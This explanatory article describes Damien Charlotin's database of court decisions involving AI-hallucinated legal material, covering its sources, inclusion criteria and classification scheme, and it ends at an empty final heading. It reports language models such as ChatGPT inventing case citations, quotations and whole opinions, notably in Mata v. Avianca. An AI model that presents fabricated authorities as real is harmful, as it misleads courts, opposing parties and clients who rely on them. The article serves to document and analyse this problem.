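# Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases database: design, sources and inclusion criteria

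## Where the database came from and what it offers

The AI Hallucination Cases database is a public list of court and tribunal decisions about false material from generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request) that was used in a case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started the list in April 2025 and still maintains it. It covers dozens of countries, though about two thirds of the entries come from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

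### Citations, and how a language model invents one

A lawyer who wants a court to accept a point of law has to show where it comes from. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Australia, it comes mainly from earlier decisions. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and a ruling from elsewhere may still persuade. A brief, the written argument that a party files, is therefore full of citations, short codes that tell the reader where to find each decision. Judges and their clerks look up many of these but cannot look up all of them. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the Utah Court of Appeals warned in Garner v. Kadince in May 2025 that the state's judges need to rely on lawyers to check authorities and should not have to check each one themselves. An Israeli judge called precedents "the beating heart of the pleadings" the same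 month, when rejecting a request full of invented judgments.

Hallucination is the usual word for false content that a generative AI system produces and presents as real. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) uses the word for output that is fluent and persuasive but factually wrong, unfaithful to the input or logically inconsistent. In court filings, it most often means a citation to a decision that no court issued.

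Fabricated citations can closely resemble real ones. In an appeal in Hawaii, a lawyer cited Greenspan v. Greenspan as "121 Hawai‘i 60, 71, 214 P.3d 557, 568 (App. 2009)". This gives volume 121 of the Hawaii reports, the page where the decision supposedly starts (60) and the page of the relevant passage (71), then the same details for volume 214 of the Pacific Reporter, and finally the level of court and the year. The format is correct and the volumes are real, but there is no such case. The court found that the volume and page numbers led to other decisions, including Estate of Roxas v. Marcos, and ordered the lawyer to pay 100 dollars.

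A language model can do this because it writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word or fragment, based on the text so far and patterns in an enormous body of training text. As Cai puts it in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, such models predict probable words and do not verify facts. Legal citations vary so little in form that a model trained on many thousands of them can reproduce the form almost without fail. But the volume and page for a particular case are arbitrary facts that may appear in the training text only a handful of times, or never. A model that lacks them will still continue the citation, likely with a plausible-looking number. EHU's university guide *AI hallucinations* explains invented academic references in much the same way, saying that the model fills gaps in its information with details that appear reasonable.

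### Mata v. Avianca

Most lawyers learned about AI hallucinations from Mata v. Avianca, which a federal judge in Manhattan decided on 22 June 2023. The plaintiff had sued the airline for a personal injury, and Avianca had asked the court to dismiss the claim. The plaintiff's lawyers, at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The brief they filed relied on at least six decisions that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines and Martinez v. Delta Airlines. These fake decisions contained made-up quotations and citations to other cases.

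Avianca's lawyers and the court then asked about these decisions. The plaintiff's lawyers stood by them at first and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they contained more false citations.

Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He ordered them and their firm to pay a total of 5,000 dollars, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, Castel sanctioned the lawyers because they had failed as gatekeepers and then chosen to "double down" when they could have corrected the record, not for the original mistake alone. American federal procedure requires a lawyer's arguments to rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing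 it, and Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now quote that line to lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Mata was the famous case, but not the earliest. Charlotin's list includes a Brazilian case in which an electoral court fined a lawyer on 14 April 2023 for filing a "fable" written with ChatGPT. Three weeks later, the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed an appeal by a man without a lawyer and found that the authorities he cited were fictitious. The judges suspected that he had some help from ChatGPT. The Mata story did spread, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled as naive his 2023 assumption that it would spread far enough to keep lawyers from making the same mistake. His post, *AI Hallucination Cases*, pointed readers to Charlotin's list.

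### Charlotin and his reasons for counting

As a doctoral student at Cambridge in 2020, Charlotin built a database of nearly 200,000 citations to go with his thesis on how parties cite authorities in international legal disputes. This work led him to teach legal data analysis, which he describes as essentially coding for lawyers, at the business school HEC Paris and at Sciences Po, and later to teach about AI and the legal profession. Schmidt's *Event* (2026), a lecture notice, also lists him as Chief Data Officer of IAReporter, a publication on investment arbitration, and says he practises public international law. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) introduced him as an independent practitioner at Pelekan Data Consulting in Paris and a research fellow at HEC's Smart Law Hub.

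Charlotin's database grew out of his teaching. In April 2025 he was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised that there was little data on hallucinations. "I wanted to be sure that hallucinations were actually an issue," he told Robert, and if they were, he wanted to know to what extent. He began collecting decisions without knowing how many he would find.

After a year and a half, Charlotin considers the problem fairly small. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he said in the same interview, and he attributed a recent fall in his counts largely to better models and tools. He does not treat the list as an argument against using AI in legal work. In an earlier interview for The Independent's *Mistake-filled legal briefs show the limits of relying on AI tools at work*, he called AI a potential boon with pitfalls that can catch even sophisticated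 users. He has also said that an AI blunder need not destroy a lawyer's case. The AFP news agency's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that remark alongside a case in which a judge fined a lawyer 1,000 dollars over false or misrepresented quotations but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin builds tools on language models for his own practice and trains lawyers to work with AI.

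Charlotin sounded more worried in the abstract of "The Authority of Style", a lecture he gave in April 2026, which treats hallucinations as a deeper problem than careless use. A language model works with probabilities, while a legal citation is either right or wrong. In his account, fluent text hides this mismatch, and readers start to trust a document because it sounds like law, when they should trust the source behind it. He warned of "epistemic pollution", meaning false authorities that settle into the legal record. He also argued that technical remedies such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches real documents for the model to write from, would not be enough without better habits of checking.

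That is hard to reconcile with his November 2026 description of hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue" that developers can partly fix. A person can believe both that the cases are few and that the habit behind them is dangerous. But his emphasis on whether better software solves the problem does seem to have shifted during 2026, perhaps because his own counts had begun to fall.

### What a visitor to the site gets

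The database is a web page with one long table. Each row normally covers one decision or one matter. It gives the case name, the court, the date, who used the AI, which tool they used (if known), the kind of false material involved, what the court did about it and any sum of money involved. Visitors can search the table and filter it by country, type of party and nature of the hallucination. The criteria for including a decision are in a footnote to the introduction above the table.

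Many entries open into a summary, and the summaries vary in length and detail. The one for Mata has several paragraphs under headings for the AI use, the hallucinations, the ruling and the judge's reasoning, while the one for Brick v. Gallatin County, a Montana case, consists of "Fabricated citations" and "Warning". Some entries link to related documents, such as an earlier order or a lawyer's own explanation of what went wrong, and some credit the person who reported the case. Charlotin also updates old entries. He first summarised Ko v. Li, an Ontario case of May 2025, as ending without a fine for the lawyer, and later added that she had not been fully honest with the court and faced renewed contempt proceedings. For decisions in other languages, he sometimes quotes a machine translation and says so. The Israeli judge's phrase "beating heart", for example, is from a translation by Google's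 Gemini 2.5.

The whole table is free to download as a CSV file. Its fields include the area of law and whether the court imposed a professional sanction. Most outside research on the database starts from this file. A study published by Stanford CIS, for instance, uses 114 American cases involving lawyers, taken from the version downloaded on 9 October 2025.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the data is under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish it, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The notice for Charlotin's 2026 lecture called the database "proprietary". This presumably meant only that he had built it himself, but it would be safer to check the terms on the site before republishing the data in bulk.

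In February 2026 the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cited the database by name in Fletcher v. Experian and described Charlotin as "a French lawyer and data scientist".

### Artificial Authority and PelAIkan

The database page also points visitors to Artificial Authority, Charlotin's Substack newsletter, which has weekly commentary on cases like those in the table and on what they mean for legal practice. He has also written about the companies that sell AI to lawyers. In one article, summarised by the legal research site LLRX, he compares what vendors used to promise about hallucinations with what they promise now, and finds that most of them overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. In Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal, a May 2025 California case in his database, a lawyer who had to explain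 a false citation said it came from Lexis+ AI, whose maker had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

Charlotin describes PelAIkan as an automated reference checker, based on the database, that also detects hallucinations. The user submits a document, and the software checks its references before a court or an opponent does. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) found in June 2026 that PelAIkan had paid plans and a free tier covering three documents a month, but the link to the prices was broken.

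Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five types. A citation checker can find two of them, citations that do not exist and citations attached to the wrong case name, by looking up the citation in a database. For the other three, which include altered quotations and real cases cited for something they do not hold, it needs the text of the opinion. The non-profit Free Law Project runs a free Citation Lookup that shows whether a cited case exists. Hicks, writing for the project, says it does not check whether the case supports the argument. Charlotin offers sample PelAIkan reports and a demonstration on request, but the introduction to his database gives no accuracy figure for the tool.

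Charlotin also sells a citation checker, PelAIkan, and a long and growing list of cases is good advertising for it. He is open about this interest. The introduction to the database names PelAIkan as his own work, and the table has a column of sample reports beside the court decisions. Charlotin decides what goes on the list, but the risk of outright inflation looks small, because an entry normally rests on a court decision that sceptics can read for themselves. He doesn't exaggerate the danger in interviews either. He told the ABA Journal that there are not that many cases and that better models are reducing them, which someone mainly concerned with selling PelAIkan would be unlikely to say. His commercial interest could more easily affect how hard he searches and which doubtful decisions he includes.

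## Which cases are included and how they are found

Charlotin gives the inclusion criteria in a footnote on the database page. He kept the same wording as the list grew from 912 cases to 1,455 in May 2026, and Vaquill found it still in place that October. A case qualifies if it has a decision that deals with the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes an exception for some cases in which the use of AI remained an allegation.

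### The rule

"Decision" covers any document in which a court or tribunal takes up the problem, so a case can be listed long before it ends. The entry for Boyd v. Lee, a Maryland case, rests on an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not sanction them. Decisions by bodies outside the ordinary courts also count, such as those of the US Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about how federal agencies award contracts. A case can be listed even if the court punishes no one. Charlotin records neither a warning nor a penalty for Choi v. Slopinski, a British Columbia case with one fabricated authority, so NPR's (2025) description of the list as cases that ended in warnings or other punishments is too narrow.

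"More than a passing reference" is harder to define, and Charlotin gives no minimum. Some entries clearly meet this standard. In Luther v. Oklahoma DHS, a federal judge had "serious reason to believe" that the plaintiff had used AI to help draft her objection, explained that such tools often cite authorities that do not exist, and threatened sanctions if she cited more of them. The entry for X v. Board of Trustees of Governors State University, also from May 2025, meets it much less clearly. The judge could not find a case called Gunn v. McKinney and reminded the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, that the federal rule on honest filings still applied. The passage Charlotin quotes does not mention AI, and the judge left open the possibility of a typographical error. Unless the opinion discusses AI elsewhere, Charlotin must have inferred AI use from the missing case.

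The court must also have found, or implied, that the material was hallucinated. A judge can usually establish that a citation is false by looking it up, but it is harder to know who or what invented it unless someone confesses. An Israeli judge made a strong implied finding in Fox v. Assum, reasoning that he could not see how a reference to an entirely fictional judgment would come about "except through the use of artificial intelligence". An October 2025 bankruptcy case from Georgia is much weaker. According to Charlotin, the court noted only that a citation it could not locate might be an AI hallucination.

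Charlotin labels such entries "implied". He told Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, that the label means the court suspects AI use and no party has admitted it. Not every entry quite fits that definition. In Newbern v. Desoto County School District, a Mississippi federal court found that several of the plaintiff's key authorities did not exist, but Charlotin, rather than the court, appears to have inferred from the "structure and specificity" of the fakes that AI had invented them.

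He is probably right most of the time, because people did not often invent whole cases with plausible citations before software could do it for them. Still, the inference can be wrong. Eugene Volokh discussed six cases involving fake citations and quotations in *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. He thought unchecked AI was the likely cause in all six but conceded that a human could have made the error unaided.

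Charlotin interprets the rest of the rule broadly. "Party" includes people who are not parties in the legal sense, such as experts and judges. The database lists a German case in which the court cut an expert's fee to zero over fabricated material, and a Colombian case in which the Supreme Court quashed an order where a judge had relied on false quotations. The hallucination also does not have to be a citation. In Lozano González v. Roberge, a landlord living in Mexico asked ChatGPT to translate articles of Quebec's civil code and tried to repossess a rental property based on the translation, which had a completely different meaning from the original.

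### The exception

Charlotin says that he also includes "some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed", and calls this "a judgment call on my part". The wording is a little puzzling, because the footnote already covers AI use that someone "merely alleged". The two statements are consistent if the exception removes only the need for a court to find that AI was used. It would then cover a case where the court agrees that a citation is false and the opponent blames ChatGPT, but the court does not decide the cause. On a broader reading, the exception would also cover cases where the falsity itself is only alleged.

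Charlotin seems to use the generous reading at times. In Logan v. LVNV Funding, a Utah case that ended in a warning, he describes the problem as "Alleged AI-hallucinated case quotations". He doesn't explain how he picks the "some" decisions included this way, and the table has no column that marks them, so a researcher who wanted to exclude them would have to read the decisions one by one.

### What stays off the list

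The largest group of missing cases probably involves fakes that nobody noticed. Detection can depend on luck. In Vechtel v. Gershoni, an Israeli judge caught a false quotation because the plaintiffs had attributed it to one of her own judgments. In Grimmer v. Citibank, the bank's lawyers identified the nonexistent cases in their reply, and the plaintiff then admitted using an AI drafting tool. If neither the opponent nor the judge checks a citation, no decision will mention that it is fake. In the University of North Carolina Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian who has read many of these opinions finds it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the instances in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

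The database includes a case only if the court has written about the hallucination. *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, a 2025 analysis by the American law firm MBHB, pointed out that the list therefore necessarily understates the problem. A lawyer whose opponent spots a fake case might withdraw the brief, apologise and never appear in the table. Accusations that the judge ignores are also left out.

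Charlotin also leaves out false citations with no link to AI, writing that he does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of all fake citations. He excludes harmless AI use too, so a lawyer who drafts every brief with ChatGPT but checks every reference would not be listed.

### Four entries near the edge

In Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line, a Tennessee federal case from November 2025, the trucking company told the court that Warfield's filings relied on incorrect and nonexistent citations. According to Charlotin's summary, the court noted the allegation, imposed no sanctions, and dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over the company. If that is all the court did, it never found or implied that the citations were false, so the case doesn't meet the rule and qualifies only under the generous reading of the exception. Even then it fits poorly, because the summary mentions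 an allegation of bad citations but not of AI use.

In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, but did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. PelAIkan, Charlotin's citation checker, identified at least two, along with several misrepresentations, and Charlotin links to its report. If the warning was about suspected AI use, the exception is enough to include Mendez in the database. But Charlotin also records a fabricated authority in the entry, and his footnote has no exception for fabrications identified by software rather than by a court.

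Mendez is the clearest case of Charlotin's commercial interest affecting the data. The entry also serves as an advertisement, because it presents PelAIkan as catching what a federal judge had not established. Charlotin discloses all this in the entry, and a sceptical reader can look up the citations in the linked report. But a researcher who downloads the table and counts fabricated authorities will not be able to tell PelAIkan's findings from the court's without reading the summary.

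The Manchester entry has the weakest support. Charlotin calls it "Unknown case", dates it 29 May 2023, and cites a report in the Law Society Gazette, an English legal magazine, about a person without a lawyer who had used fabricated citations. He adds that it is unclear whether there was any formal decision. The rule requires a decision, and the exception also covers only "judicial decisions", so by Charlotin's own criteria the case should not be on the list unless someone finds a ruling. It was still there in May 2026. Perhaps he kept it because it is one of the earliest known incidents.

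Gharavi v. Google, decided in California in January 2026, has the opposite problem, because the court ruled on a false citation but Charlotin's summary does not link it to generative AI. A declaration had cited a Wisconsin criminal case that does not exist. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, found it inadvertent, and denied a motion for sanctions. Charlotin lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, but research services also contain conventional databases, which can have errors of their own. In other entries that name a research service, such as United States v. Burke, he specifies the AI product (in that case "Westlaw's AI tools"). If an AI feature of Bloomberg Law invented the citation, Gharavi clearly meets the rule. If someone only alleged that AI was to blame, it needs the exception. If a conventional database was wrong, it is one of the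 other fake citation cases that Charlotin says he does not track.

Removing all four would barely change a list of more than 2,000. They matter more because they show that an entry is Charlotin's reading of a document, so doubtful cases have to be settled by checking the document itself.

### How cases reach Charlotin

Charlotin relies heavily on other people to find cases. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had at first found three or four examples a month, but by then often received that many in a day. The article, which Currier (2025) and Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* both excerpted, described a growing network of lawyers who look for opinions in which judges scold other lawyers over AI. They set up alerts on services such as LexisNexis for phrases like "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases", and pass on what they find.

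One of them, the Los Angeles lawyer Robert Freund, had publicly flagged more than four dozen examples in 2025 by the time the article appeared. One was a Texas bankruptcy filing that cited a 1985 case called Brasher v. Stewart, which AI had invented along with 31 other citations. These details match the database entry for Kheir v. Titan Team, where Charlotin credits Freund as the source.

Anyone else can also send in a case. The database page invites readers to get in touch, and in its early days Charlotin jokingly promised to reply within five minutes. The list grew from 138 cases to 149 in three days that June, according to eDiscovery Today.

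The credits give a rough idea of who contributes. Charlotin names a source for 22 of 100 entries from two periods, 4 to 17 November 2025 and 9 to 23 January 2026. Seventeen of those credits go to Jesse Schaefer, all for American cases, including Warfield. Freund has two, Courtready has two (both for Quebec cases), and Andrés Vanegas Canosa has one, for the Colombian Supreme Court decision. The other 78 entries have no credit, but Charlotin didn't necessarily find them all himself, since he may not name everyone who writes to him.

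Eugene Volokh was counting AI hallucination cases before Charlotin's database existed. In March 2025 he searched Westlaw, a major American legal research service, and found 11 opinions from the previous 30 days that mentioned material AI had probably hallucinated (The Volokh Conspiracy, *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material*, 2025). Charlotin credits him for at least two entries from May 2025, Concord v. Anthropic and Ramirez v. Humala. The Volokh Conspiracy's later *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) took its figure of 17 from Charlotin's database, so it is not an independent check on his numbers.

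Much less is known about what Charlotin does himself. The database page links to a FAQ, but neither the page's introduction nor the press coverage explains which services he searches, what terms he uses or how often he looks. They also don't say how he checks submissions, or whether a second person reviews entries before he publishes them. He complained about the workload in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*: "It's really starting to feel a bit too much." If he searched less, or his most active contributors lost interest, new entries would slow down even if courts issued just as many decisions.

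### Editor's notes as a search tool

Judges describe fake citations in many ways. Australian judges wrote of "fictitious" authorities, a German court wrote of "Fehlzitate" (wrong citations), and the judge in the Governors State case mentioned only a citation that nobody had been able to locate. An alert for "artificial intelligence" would miss a passage like that. Westlaw and its main competitor, Lexis, attach a standard notice to decisions that discuss fake citations, which has made searching easier, more or less by accident.

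The notices go back to Mata. According to UNC Law Library, Judge Castel attached a copy of the invented Varghese opinion to his ruling, and both services at first loaded its full text and turned the citations inside it into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image of the fake opinion and added disclaimers. Both now have a regular procedure, and Westlaw puts its notice near the top of a decision within a day or two of adding the decision. The notice in use in June 2026 warns of unverified citations "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel".

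Because the notice always uses the same wording, one search finds every decision that carries it, whatever words the judge chose. The North Carolina librarian had followed these cases with a WestClip alert, a saved Westlaw search that reports new results automatically. The alert stopped working in about May 2026 because Westlaw had changed the wording of its notice, which the librarian discovered only when no new results came. Lexis was replacing its own notice at almost the same time, and in early June users could not yet search for the new text. Anyone who tracks cases this way could miss weeks of decisions without realising it. Westlaw has since added "Use of artificial intelligence" to its subject index, which gives searchers another way to find cases, although its editors had put only 54 headnotes (short summaries of points of law) there by June.

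At least one publisher's note appears in the database. Charlotin's whole summary of Montgomery v. AFL-CIO, a Tennessee case that Schaefer sent in, is an editor's note about citations that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". It is unclear whether anyone found the case by searching for the note. The note doesn't mention AI, and a publisher's editor wrote it rather than the judge, so it is a good reason to open the decision but can't replace the finding that Charlotin's rule requires.

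Alerts cannot find decisions that the services do not hold. Most American court decisions come from state trial courts, and according to The Volokh Conspiracy, these generally do not appear on Westlaw, Lexis or anywhere else Charlotin could easily spot them. Volokh had raised the same problem in the blog's earlier post *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), when the list had 87 cases, and he expected it to apply to courts in other countries too.

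## How each case is classified

Charlotin records each decision in ten columns. Some contain standard codes that a computer can count, and others contain free text that someone has to read before counting.

### Court, country and date

The column after the case name gives the court, usually abbreviated, with the country in brackets. "D. Colorado (USA)" is the federal trial court for Colorado, and "CA Texas (USA)" is a Texas court of appeals. "SC" stands for Supreme Court, which is the highest court in Nevada ("SC Nevada") but mainly a trial court in New York ("SC New York"). For several Israeli decisions, the column says only "Israel". Charlotin labels the country filter "State", which is normal usage in international law, but Americans may take it to mean a U.S. state.

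Each entry is dated by the court's decision, not by the filing that contained the false material. In Mata v. Avianca, for example, the plaintiff's lawyers filed their brief on 1 March 2023, but the entry is dated 22 June, the day of the sanctions order. Yearly totals therefore show when courts wrote about hallucinations, which may be months after they were filed.

When a case has several rulings, Charlotin doesn't always choose its date the same way. For Mid Central Operating Engineers v. Hoosiervac, an Indiana case, he uses the final ruling of May 2025, although the court first recommended sanctions in February. For In re Dayal, an Australian case, he keeps the August 2024 date, even though he has added the restrictions that a regulator placed on the lawyer in September 2025. Vaquill also found one American entry with no date.

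### The party using AI

Most entries have either "Lawyer" or "Pro Se Litigant" (someone who appears in court without a lawyer) in the party column. Vaquill downloaded the CSV file on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved a pro se litigant, 587 (39%) involved a lawyer, and about 20 involved neither.

The column also has labels for other people, such as the judge in the Colombian case (STC17832-2025) and the expert in the German one (Darmstadt, 19 O 527/16). In Kjoller v. California, the party was a prosecutor, and the court issued an order to show cause over one fabricated case and two misrepresented authorities. Vaquill found its 587 entries by searching for the word "lawyer", so that count excludes entries marked "Prosecutor", even though prosecutors are lawyers.

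The database does not always make clear whether the party column names the person who used the AI or the person responsible for the filing. In Ramirez v. Humala, a paralegal used AI research tools and passed four invented cases to a lawyer, who included them in a filing. Charlotin lists the party as "Paralegal". In Garner v. Kadince, an unlicensed law clerk got a fake case from ChatGPT and the firm's lawyers included it in a filing, but Charlotin lists the party as "Lawyer".

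The table has no column for the size of a lawyer's firm. Stanford CIS had to look up firm sizes for its study of 114 cases, and sometimes guessed from a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith" that a lawyer worked alone.

### The AI tool

Courts often don't find out which tool a person used, and many don't need to know. Among the 587 entries for American lawyers, Vaquill counted 321 marked "Implied", 145 marked "Unidentified" and 117 that named a tool. The other four are presumably blank. Nearly four fifths of these entries therefore don't identify the product. A year earlier, Burton found a similar share of implied cases, 195 of 342, in a count that included pro se litigants.

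Of the 117, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. These numbers are approximate because some entries name several tools and Charlotin doesn't write the names consistently. For example, ChatGPT appears as "CHATGPT 3" in one entry and "OpenAI ChatGPT-4o" in another. The numbers are also a poor guide to which tool makes the most mistakes, because ChatGPT has a huge number of users and a lawyer who names three products may not know which one produced the fake case. In Fletcher v. Experian, according to Vaquill, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court did not determine where the errors came from.

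"Unidentified" should mean that someone admitted using AI without naming the tool, while "Implied" should mean that AI use was suspected but not admitted. Some older entries don't follow this distinction. In a 2024 case against New York City's education department, Charlotin notes that the plaintiff did not admit using AI, but he still marks the tool "Unidentified". He does the same for Byrd v. Woodland Springs, where the Texas court wrote that it could not tell whether Byrd had used ChatGPT. The count of 145 may therefore include some people who never admitted using AI.

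### The nature of the hallucination

This column has the most structure. Charlotin picks a category, then the kind of material, and then gives a number. He has four categories:

- Fabricated: the source does not exist.
- False quotes: the source does not contain the words attributed to it.
- Misrepresented: the source is real, but it does not say or decide what the filing claims.
- Outdated advice: the filing relies on an overturned decision or a repealed law.

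For the first three, the kind of material can be case law, a legal norm (a statute, regulation or other rule), a doctrinal work (scholarly writing about law), exhibits and submissions (evidence and other papers in the case), or "other". Outdated advice has its own two kinds, overturned case law and repealed law.

One Israeli class action, Mahala Association v. Clalit Health Services, has items in all four categories. The lawyer had relied on an AI-enabled legal database. Charlotin records three fabricated items (a case, a legal norm, and an exhibit or submission), one false quotation from a case, five misrepresentations (four of cases and one of a legal norm), and one decision that another court had overturned.

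The scheme works well for citations but less well for other uses of AI. In a Dutch tax case, the appellant asked ChatGPT for cars comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast and used the list to argue for a lower valuation. The court rejected the comparison because nobody had checked it against what an ordinary buyer would consider similar. Charlotin codes this as one misrepresented case and one misrepresented exhibit or submission, so a reader could not tell from the codes that the AI output was a list of cars. In Matter of Weber, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot and could not explain how Copilot worked. Charlotin used no code for this case and wrote "Unverifiable AI Calculation Process" instead.

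The choice of category can be uncertain even for citations. Charlotin appears to have entered one Brazilian matter twice, once under the claimant's name and once as Reclamação 78.890. Both entries concern a Supreme Federal Court ruling of 12 May 2025 on a petition with a MobiOffice watermark, and both mention a false account of the same binding rule, Súmula Vinculante 6. In each entry he codes three fabricated cases and one misrepresented case, but he codes the remaining item, a legal norm, as a false quotation in one and a misrepresentation in the other. This one example suggests that the choice between those two categories depends partly on how he reads a decision on a given day.

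### Why Mata has ten fabricated cases

The counts, like the categories, need careful reading. Charlotin codes *Mata v. Avianca* as 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresented cases, but his summary mentions "at least six" nonexistent decisions. He doesn't explain the difference. Judge Castel's order goes through many of the false citations one by one, so readers can use it to work out a likely explanation.

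Six of the ten are the decisions that the lawyers admitted ChatGPT had made up: Varghese, Miller, Petersen, Shaboon, Martinez and Durden. The other four are cited in Varghese, and Castel found that they did not exist either. One of these four is Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp., whose citation gives the volume and page of Gibbs v. Maxwell House.

Varghese also contains the false quotation and the seven misrepresented cases. The quotation is about an aviation treaty and does not appear in the Supreme Court decision cited for it, El Al v. Tseng. Five of the misrepresented cases are real decisions with correct citations that do not support the argument, including one about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct that Varghese cites on bankruptcy. The other two, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines and In re BDC 56, have the names of real cases but the volume and page numbers of different ones.

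| | Cited in Varghese | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| False quotes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misrepresented | 7 | 0 | 7 |

This is a reconstruction, but it matches all three of Charlotin's numbers. If it is right, 12 of the 18 items come from the text of a single fake opinion, and six is probably a better count than ten of the invented decisions the lawyers put forward themselves. The list of 18 is also incomplete, because Castel wrote that three of the other fake opinions had "similar deficiencies" but did not list them.

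For other cases, the coded number is far too low. In Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority, an English case, Bandla cited at least 27 cases that the regulator could not find, but Charlotin codes only two as fabricated. In Delano Crossing v. County of Wright, his summary describes five AI-generated citations to decisions that did not exist, but he codes one fabricated case and three misrepresentations. Perhaps he counted only the examples that the court discussed in detail, or used the number as a minimum. Adding up the column will not give the total number of fake citations, and the presence of a category is more reliable than the number beside it.

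### The Princeton taxonomy

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes in full the five types of citation error that Princeton CITP summarised. Liu and colleagues drew the types from American court filings, then planted examples of each in excerpts from real briefs to test whether AI systems could detect them.

| What is wrong | Database category | Princeton type |
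|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Fabricated | Non-existent citation |
| A real case name has another case's reference | None of its own | Case name mismatch |
| The case is right but the page is wrong | None of its own | Incorrect pincite |
| The quoted words are not in the source | False quotes | Verbatim misquote |
| A real source does not support the point | Misrepresented | Content misrepresentation |
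| The law has since changed | Outdated advice | None |

Zicherman and BDC 56, the two misplaced citations in Mata, are case name mismatches in the Princeton scheme. Charlotin seems to have counted them as misrepresented, together with real cases cited correctly but for the wrong point. His codes cannot separate the two problems, although a simple database lookup catches only the mismatches.

An invented name with a real reference, like Holliday, is also hard to classify under the Princeton scheme. Liu and colleagues define a mismatch as a name and a reference that belong to two different real cases, which excludes Holliday. Their shorter definition for Princeton CITP requires only that the reference lead to a real case other than the one named, which includes it. Lexis's planned label is clearer. UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that Lexis would mark such a citation as a fictional case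 name with a real but unrelated reference.

A pincite is the part of a citation that gives the exact page. Charlotin has no code for wrong pincites, which would be tedious to track and are often harmless. Liu and colleagues found that none of the AI systems they tested could detect wrong pincites reliably, partly because free legal databases often lack the official page numbers. Their evidence that courts worry about this error is thin, because their example is an Ohio case in which the judge warned a lawyer for omitting pincites, not for getting them wrong.

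Neither Charlotin's scheme nor that of Liu and colleagues separates a slightly altered quotation from an invented one. For their test, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words with synonyms and kept the meaning, but their definition covers any quotation that does not match the source exactly. A false quote in Charlotin's table could likewise have one wrong word or be a whole paragraph that no judge wrote.

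The database also classifies fabricated laws, while Liu and colleagues deal only with citations to cases. For example, an Israeli prosecutor cited a nonexistent law on "institutional computers" to keep hold of a seized phone, which Charlotin codes as a fabricated legal norm. The Princeton types allow one citation to have several faults at once, whereas Charlotin's totals don't show whether a false quotation and a misrepresentation in the same entry concern one citation or two.

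### Outcome

Charlotin describes each outcome in his own words, and the outcomes are often mild. Of the 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, he recorded a warning in 21, an order to show cause in 4 and no outcome in 9. An order to show cause is not a sanction, though it may lead to one. Some serious outcomes are not responses to the use of AI. For Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions, he recorded "Appeal dismissed", but the Australian judges dismissed the appeal because its grounds had no merit.

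Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, about one in five, have a "yes" in the CSV file's field for professional sanctions. That figure leaves out some entries in which a lawyer or firm was penalized, since Vaquill also counted 158 entries with an amount above 1 dollar, and at least 42 of those have no "yes". Charlotin presumably reserves the "yes" for professional discipline, such as a suspension or a referral to a bar authority.

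Charlotin sometimes revises an outcome when a later ruling changes it. In Hoosiervac, a lawyer had cited a different fake case in each of three briefs. The first ruling recommended a sanction of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief, but the court eventually imposed $6,000. Charlotin lists $6,000 in the penalty column and keeps the earlier figure in the summary. In Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security, a magistrate judge sanctioned the lawyer, and the court reversed all the sanctions but reinstated two on other grounds. An unchanged entry could mean that there was no later ruling or that Charlotin has not heard of one.

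### Monetary penalty

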